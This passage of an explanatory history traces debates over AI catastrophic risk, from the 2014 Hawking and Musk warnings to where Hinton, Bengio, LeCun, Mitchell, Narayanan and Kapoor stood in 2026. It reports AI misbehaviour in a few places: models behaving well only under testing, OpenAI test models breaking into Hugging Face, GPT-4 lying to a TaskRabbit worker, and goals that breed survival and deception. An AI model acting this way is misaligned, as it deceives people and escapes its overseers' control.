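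Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against the paperclip machine. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Systems that behave well only while people are testing them are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Calling it "mere" is justified only if detection keeps ahead of deception. They expect it to because defenders can use AI too and can examine a system's insides. That hope is reasonable, but they cannot yet point to a method that reliably works.

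They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the real risk might be zero and research could show as much. They argue that it resembles the case of YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true answer was always either yes or no, and further measurement settled it. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because no amount of study would reveal whether it will happen. But astronomers treated the 2 per cent chance as a reason to watch the asteroid closely. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects six of their theses, including this one, and objects to inventing a category of speculative risk in order to give it a low priority.

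Narayanan and Kapoor do not put a probability on disaster, and they think the available estimates are too subjective to guide policy. Modest changes to Carlsmith's calculation produce results that differ by a factor of 64, which supports their view. But they also describe their account as the median outcome, so someone could agree that AI will most likely behave like a normal technology and still accept Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

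They therefore favor resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better-defended computer networks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, all of which would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because the knowledge is already widespread and because everything built on a few dominant models would have the same weaknesses. They admit one conflict, which is that releasing models for anyone to download spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain if it is not.

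### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stood in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs and growth but rejected their calm about danger in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), agreeing that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Safety from attackers depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that programs for finding software flaws had far outperformed unaided humans for years and were free to download, and that defenders had put them to good use.

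Kapoor and Narayanan also compare restricting AI with nuclear nonproliferation, which took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and by their estimate models that anyone can download were only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. Their proposal is weakest on who would do this work. They acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to work together, that the US government is bad at this, and that its record so far is "underwhelming".

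Their concession about attackers may cover more than they intended. In 2025 they had written that AI's risks come mainly from deploying systems rather than developing them. But OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, two months after the reply to Thompson. The models had no customers and had not earned trust by doing less important jobs well, the process that was supposed to filter out the paperclip machine. An AI system that gets loose, like a human attacker, doesn't need an organisation to adopt it. The intrusion fell far short of a catastrophe, though, and better security of the kind they recommend is an obvious response.

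By then Narayanan was describing his framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. "We're not AI skeptics", he told the conference in Seoul that July. In November he and Kapoor founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and still regard resilience as the most neglected.

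One of the new organisation's main projects is to measure how close machines are to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual tests are misleading because they use tasks with easily checked answers. In August 2026 they reported on two harder trials in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents open-ended research questions, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

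## How did the question reach the newspapers in 2014, and how did AI researchers respond?

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought the fear of AI to people who would never have read Bostrom. Neither worked on AI. Many AI researchers disliked the coverage that followed, and in January 2015 some of them wrote a letter that tried to restate the concern in terms the whole field could accept. Several newspapers and websites reported the letter as another warning about machines taking over.

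### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, an opinion article by Hawking, Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas about a superhuman machine, and warned readers not to dismiss such machines as science fiction. They wrote that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI in roughly that way. They complained that hardly anybody outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

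One of the four was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark had just helped to found, though the note about the authors lists only his university post and his latest book. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, 33 people met at Tegmark's home that April to discuss existential threats from technology and decided to set up the institute. It had no paid staff, but Tegmark was good at recruiting famous people. Tallinn became a co-founder, and the actors Morgan Freeman, who was also in *Transcendence*, and Alan Alda joined a board.

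Tegmark had put the Independent article together and recruited his co-authors. The article also discussed autonomous weapons, economic upheaval and the possible end of disease and poverty. The American broadcaster CNBC ran the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that summer. On 3 August Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another post he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Pasick (2014) reproduced both posts in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, though neither mentions robots. The story also reached Idaho, where East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear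 Weapons* (2014) told readers that the book would not be on sale in the United States until 1 September.

This dense work of philosophy then became a New York Times best-seller. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), suggested that the book resonated with readers because AI had recently made striking advances. Recommendations from Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, presumably helped as well.

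On 24 October, at an aerospace symposium at MIT, an audience member asked Musk about AI. He said it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight. He also compared AI's developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Regulation was his only practical proposal, but Kedmey (2014) reported his answer under the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mentions that he had joined the centre's advisory board several months earlier. He had also invested in an AI company called Vicarious, which he said he did to keep an eye on the risks.

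Hawking also made his best-known remark when asked about something else. In December the BBC asked him about a new version of his communication system, which contained a basic form of AI. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

Apart from the Independent article, these warnings were a few sentences long and gave almost no reasons. People who had worked on the argument for years began to correct the popular version. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) put the arrival of human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did, but called for research to start soon because the work might take several decades. The fear it described was that a machine would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other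 goal, not that it would "wake up" and decide to do so.

### A mild letter and its headlines

FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, closed to journalists so that people could speak freely. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, helped organise the programme with DeepMind's three founders. That panel had left out Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, but both men took part in the conference, as did Vinge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists as many themed sessions on economics and law as on human-level AI and the intelligence explosion. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn.

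On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It said that AI research was progressing steadily and that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". It recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The closest it came to a warning was the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", although an accompanying document on research topics has a section on superintelligence.

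More than 8,000 people signed. They included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, three leading figures in deep learning, as well as Etzioni, Hawking, Musk and Yudkowsky. LeCun and Yudkowsky both signed, so a signature is poor evidence of what the signer thought about extinction.

Statt's report for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which Statt admitted was decades away. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that neither CNET nor BBC News had quoted anyone who helped write the letter, and that news outlets were treating it as a call to rein in research. Some coverage was fairer, such as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*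 (2015), which has an accurate headline but carries a picture of a humanoid robot called Roboy and names Hawking, Tallinn and Musk first among the signatories.

Selman told Popular Science that one purpose of the letter had been to calm the hysteria in the press. He said a takeover by superintelligent machines was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on it, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. FLI's notice of the letter, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, still lists 13 outlets as sample coverage, including CNET and the BBC.

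The Popular Science writer blamed journalists for nearly all of this and accused many of them of lying. Soon afterwards Musk promised FLI $10 million, and the writer added a note conceding that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. The reporters had misdescribed the letter, but Hawking and Musk had already said in public roughly what the headlines attributed to the whole group.

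The irritation lasted for months. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, Bengio said people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it could put off students and investors, and might lead someone who believed the claims to attack researchers. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, which Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Both men had signed the letter. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to the "harrowing headlines" and thought machines would probably never enslave humanity. In April, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused Musk, Hawking, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they did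 not understand.

Researchers had a professional interest in calm, since disappointed expectations had already led to two AI winters and a public scare might do the field more harm. They were right that most of the famous names had no expertise in AI, but Russell, who had also signed the Independent article, was an expert. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed other respected researchers who had raised the danger and argued that the camps differed less than people thought. It joked that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, without any panic or ban on research.

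### What Musk's money paid for

Musk announced his $10 million donation on 15 January 2015 and gave the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Selman had hoped the letter would calm people, but it helped to justify a gift from one of the men who had done most to alarm them. The technology site Engadget said Musk wanted to keep AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Christian Science Monitor (2015) used the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

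When Musk announced his gift, CSER (2015) explained that most of it was for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI chose 37 projects. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, an article carried by the Oxford Martin School, mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". FHI and CSER received £1 million (about $1.5 million), partly from Open Philanthropy, for joint work on policy and technical questions. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) predicted that this grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines. FHI had employed only twelve people the year before, which suggests how small the field was.

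Ten million dollars was 20 times what SIAI spent in 2011, but small by industry standards. Around the same time, Toyota gave the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus $25 million to develop a car that would never be in a collision.

Musk's next venture, OpenAI, was much bigger. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced the non-profit AI research company on 11 December 2015. Sutskever had worked on the ImageNet network in Toronto and had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Musk, Thiel, the start-up investor Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and other backers pledged $1 billion. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the announcement coincided with the field's biggest conference, which made it a convenient week to hire researchers.

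OpenAI's founders gave their reasons in a statement that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*. They wrote that because they didn't need to earn a financial return, they could aim at whatever was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. They thought it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. When it came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everybody above its own interest. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

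The pledge was a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI, and it was for building advanced AI. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had rested on a similar idea, that the best protection against a dangerous technology is for the right people to develop AI first. If AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, it was odd to guard against the danger by distributing AI as widely as possible. OpenAI's founders said this should be done "safely", but they did not explain who would decide when sharing had stopped being safe. They were free from investors until 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money.

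Fame also made the subject respectable. Scoblete (2014) wrote in a CNN opinion piece that people who worried about AI had for years been in the same category as those who see Elvis in their waffles, but in 2014 found themselves in good company. FLI began without paid staff and now has more than 35 employees. It is harder to say how many researchers the publicity recruited, because deep learning's success was attracting people to AI at the same time.

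The drawback of this publicity was that many people first encountered the argument as the plot of a film. Newspapers were partly responsible, but Musk himself chose the image of a demon, and Hawking's article opened by mentioning Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman. Critics then concentrated on refuting the film plot. Popular Science assured readers in March that no robot uprising was imminent, though Bostrom and Russell had never predicted one.

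Meanwhile, people missed how much they agreed on. Boris Katz, another AI researcher at MIT, told the Washington Post that the real trouble was "superstupid" machines that people give too much power before thinking the rules through. He offered this as an alternative to fearing superintelligence, but Wiener had raised much the same worry in 1960, and Russell was voicing it about more capable machines.

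### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". He also doubted that Bostrom had asked the right experts. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of them were attending a conference on AGI, where people might be expected to think AGI was coming soon, and that only 29 were among the hundred most cited researchers in AI.

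In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous, one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes wisdom and social skills as well as science, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied, including Hinton, Brooks and Norvig. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

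| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 74 of the 80 fellows as agreeing with him.

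One of them was Russell, who wrote a reply for the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. By Etzioni's reasoning, they argued, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same figures would have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

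They also pointed out that Bostrom's survey had included a question about harm. More than half of the most cited researchers who answered it saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

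Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's headline went beyond his evidence, because his poll asked for a date and not for opinions about danger. Their own evidence was thin, however. They cited "more than half" of Bostrom's most cited respondents, but there were at most 29 of these, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. The story about Rutherford shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong, but people have also predicted plenty of technologies that never arrived.

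Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also apologised to Bostrom by email. He was glad that all three opposed personal attacks, wanted to judge the risk by data and thought that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his poll had left out the question of danger.

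Etzioni had conceded elsewhere that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years or more (quoted in Carmichael, 2016, *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*). That left mainly the question of when to start thinking about it, which his poll was too crude to help answer. According to Carmichael, many fellows would have answered "several centuries from now" if they could, but the form grouped them with anyone who expected superintelligence in 26 years. Walsh thought the question too ambiguous and the choice of answers too coarse to support many conclusions. By 2019 Etzioni's article had a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

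### Two attempts at common ground

The hundred-year study that Horvitz had set up at Stanford published its first report in September 2016, the same month as Etzioni's article. Its panel of 17, which included Etzioni and Brooks, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. The panel found no cause for concern that AI posed an imminent threat to humankind. Bostrom and Russell could have agreed, because they had never called the threat imminent. By stopping at 2030, the panel avoided the question of whether to prepare for a threat that might come later, which was where Bostrom and Russell disagreed with Etzioni.

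FLI addressed that question directly in January 2017, when it invited more than a hundred people to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, and asked them to vote on a list of principles. It kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Many were about matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. But others contrasted with the 2009 advice to reassure the public. One advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus on them, and another called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

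FLI had chosen the guests, so the vote did not measure opinion in the profession. Still, both LeCun and Bostrom signed the principles. The principles were not binding. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it included no way to check whether they did. Hassabis of DeepMind and Sutskever of OpenAI both signed when their laboratories were already competing.

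## Why did some leading AI scientists change their minds in 2023 while others did not?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. All three had signed the mild letter of 2015. In the first half of 2023, Hinton and Bengio concluded that the technology they had helped create might destroy humanity. LeCun, who had seen the same results, thought making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem. Most of their disagreement comes from beliefs they held before those results appeared.

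### What surprised the specialists

The results came from language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable weights, almost 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network of 2012. It could often translate, do simple arithmetic or write a little code when its instructions included a few examples, though nobody had trained it separately for those tasks. ChatGPT, a related model with extra training in conversation, was released to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly better at problems that take several steps of reasoning.

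Specialists were surprised by how few new ideas ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to need. Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks slow, deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" abilities, and had argued in his papers that some ingredients were missing. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some. But he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that within a month or two he realised the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 reasoned better still, and he thought OpenAI had probably just used more computing power, longer training and perhaps better data, with no fundamental changes. If scale alone could do that much, he could no longer assume that human-level machines were far off because key ideas were missing.

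LeCun was less impressed. In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he said that the public notices progress when a company launches a product, whereas researchers had seen these advances two or three years earlier. That is fair in the case of GPT-3. But Bengio was also a researcher, and his work on a technique called attention had contributed to the design of these models.

### Hinton's and Bengio's reasons

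Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. Bengio had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but by August 2023 he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. A few weeks earlier, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had put his old range at 20 to 100 years and his confidence in the new one at 95 per cent, so the figures are rough. The change was still large enough to matter to him personally, because he now expected such machines within his grandson's childhood or early adult life.

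Hinton's second reason grew out of his research on saving energy by making computers work more like brains. He compared the two in a lecture at Cambridge that May, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. A digital computer needs a lot of power and very precise manufacturing, but these let exactly the same model run on any number of machines. A brain needs little power, but what it has learned depends on its own particular cells and dies with them. Hinton therefore called the digital model "immortal" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023).

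Digital models can also share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each read different documents and compute how to adjust their weights. All of them then adopt the average adjustment, so every copy benefits from what the others read. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's estimate that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they do this. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, one person would need about 800 years to tell another a trillion bits.

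The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a bit in a weight adjustment may carry much less meaning than a bit of speech, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Still, Hinton had identified a physical difference that education can't remove. Bengio concluded that once machines use the principles behind human intelligence, they will automatically surpass people. Unlike Good's route to superintelligence, this one doesn't require machines to redesign themselves. It also avoids Chalmers's unproven assumption that more intelligence always makes the next improvement possible.

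Their third reason was the argument, made by Omohundro and Bostrom, that almost any goal produces subgoals such as survival. Bengio told The Hub that a machine trying to survive might need to please or deceive people. Hinton was still making this argument in 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm.

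Bengio had already read Russell's version of the argument in a draft of *Human Compatible* and understood it intellectually, but he went on "somehow looking the other way" because the danger seemed to belong to a distant future. ChatGPT and GPT-4 added very little to the argument about goals, but they made the danger seem closer, so he no longer had that reason to ignore it.

Bengio has been unusually open about the psychology of changing his mind. Accepting the danger meant doubting the value of his life's work, and he suspects that most researchers prefer reassuring arguments to avoid the same doubt. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He admits that strong emotion can produce alarm as easily as denial, and writes that his own thinking is probably biased too.

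### LeCun's and Mitchell's reasons

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought language models were the wrong way to build human-level intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a paper in which he and Jacob Browning argue that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Most of what people and animals know about the physical world is never written down, so a machine can't learn it from text. LeCun wants machines to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data, which would let them predict the results of their actions. They could then plan by choosing the action whose predicted result best meets their objective. He denies that a language model is planning when it produces one word after another.

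On this view, ChatGPT's fluency is poor evidence that human-level machines are near. LeCun thought such machines were possible, but he was calm because he saw safety as a matter of ordinary engineering, not because he thought they were centuries away. Fortune (2023) reports that he compared them to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented it, but engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. LeCun expected developers to begin with machines much less intelligent than people, keep them in a closed environment where they could be switched off, and improve them step by step. In a later talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he asked for systems that are safe "by design" and contrasted them with language models, which companies make safe by fine-tuning, meaning extra training after the main training.

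LeCun was more confident than his own account of the evidence justified. He told The Hub that he had a potential solution to the problem of safe design, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He also said that if people could not make human-level AI safe, they would not build it, just as they had abandoned nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft. But no company risked losing its market to a rival by abandoning nuclear-powered cars, as one might by abandoning human-level AI.

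On one important point, he agreed with those who were alarmed. He called existing language models "intrinsically unsafe" and thought they would remain so if anyone scaled them up to human-level intelligence, which he did not believe anyone could do. In June 2023 he bet that these models would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

Melanie Mitchell also thought that language models lacked the knowledge people get from having bodies and acting on the world. She went further than LeCun and doubted that any machine would soon replace people in everything they do. She told The Hub that existing systems had no desires or agency, and that people imagine otherwise because it is hard to talk to something in ordinary language without assuming that it thinks.

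Her example was the story, reported in newspapers, that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and had lied to the worker about being a robot. Mitchell found that GPT-4 had no access to the web, and that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and typed everything in. She was right that the popular version left out most of the human help, and two years later Brookings still said that the researchers had given no guidance. But according to OpenAI's report, the model did come up with the lie, an excuse about poor eyesight.

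Mitchell thought malicious people were the only plausible route to catastrophe, and expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor later built much of their case on the same idea of resilience. Resilience is a good reason to doubt that a single attack would kill everybody, but a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, in which those institutions keep working but stop serving people. Mitchell dismissed that scenario mainly because she saw no evidence that machines would become capable enough.

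### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto in the Munk Debates, a long-running Canadian series. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Before the debate 67 per cent of the audience agreed and 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds.

The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, but the margin is unclear. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 percentage points, which would make the final vote 64 to 36, while another account gives 61 to 39. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and nobody else knows how many people replied. By either count, more than three in five voters still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing LeCun and Mitchell argue that it was not.

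The debaters spent part of the evening talking past each other. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, compares the debaters to people discussing fire. An outsider may conclude that fires are no great threat to a city because they hardly ever spread, but one reason they hardly ever spread is that the fire chief thinks about that threat constantly. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because engineers would deal with it, while his opponents argued that people had to admit the risk for that to happen.

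LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. According to Byrnes, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, about the same range Bengio gave, but through research like LeCun's own. Mitchell thought LeCun's research would fail as well.

### Should the same evidence have moved everyone?

A formula in Bengio's FAQ helps to locate these disagreements. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society makes no special effort to prevent disaster:

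- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, somebody will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, perhaps without meaning to.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

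The risk is then A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio offers no figures there, but if A, C and D are each 50 per cent and B is 90 per cent, the risk is about 24 per cent. Mitchell doubts that such machines will come in the foreseeable future, so she would lower A. If A is 1 per cent and the rest stay the same, the risk falls to about 0.5 per cent. LeCun expects good people to have more powerful AI than bad people, which suggests a high D. If D is 99 per cent and A returns to 50 per cent, the risk is again about 0.5 per cent. Two people can therefore be equally calm for unrelated reasons, and a new result may undermine one person's reason without affecting the other's.

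ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence mainly about how soon human-level AI might arrive. They should have changed the mind of anyone who, like Bengio, was calm because it seemed generations away. They gave LeCun much less reason to change his, since he already accepted that it might come within 20 years and was relying on a safe design that nobody had yet built or tested. He was too confident in that design, but he had been so before ChatGPT. Mitchell should probably have changed her mind somewhat. Tegmark told The Hub that only three years earlier most AI researchers had thought the mastery of language was decades away. Being so wrong about one supposedly distant ability is a reason for experts to be less sure about others. Byrnes similarly argues that nobody should be 99 per cent sure that any achievement in AI is more than 30 years off.

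Differing views of language models can't fully explain the split, though people often cite them. In 2023, Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but he was still very worried because researchers were trying many other approaches. He thought his biggest difference with LeCun was that LeCun believed he knew, in outline, how to build a human-level machine that obeys. Byrnes thought the same design would produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people.

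The scientists also disagreed about the burden of proof. LeCun and Mitchell wanted evidence of danger before they would call AI an existential threat, whereas Bengio wanted evidence of safety before anyone built superhuman machines. He compares this to a disagreement between Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was safer to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks AI researchers need both kinds of caution, so they should avoid claims they can't support, as Fermi did, and prepare for outcomes they can't rule out, as Szilard did.

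### Where the four stood in 2026

None of the four has changed sides since. Hinton briefed US senators in September 2026. In an interview on 6 October, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese account, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it. He wanted developers to prove that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Tegmark had proposed the same in 2023. Hinton thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He also described giving GPT his 30-year-old idea for an algorithm and getting experimental results in minutes instead of the week it used to take.

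Later that month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl", though he was pleased that Anthropic was being open about the dangers of its own products (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. He told Wiblin in a podcast interview that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that he put catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away, only slightly sooner than in his earlier forecast.

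LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build machines with world models. Smith (2025) reported that he was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before the company launched. By April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". That summer, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless for data from video and industrial sensors. He now has a large financial interest in being right, though he held the same view before he founded the company.

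Mitchell's current view of extinction risk is less clear. In 2024 she still rejected the idea of a superintelligence that ignores human values. In a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference in December 2025, she focused on measuring what machines can do and recommended the careful methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

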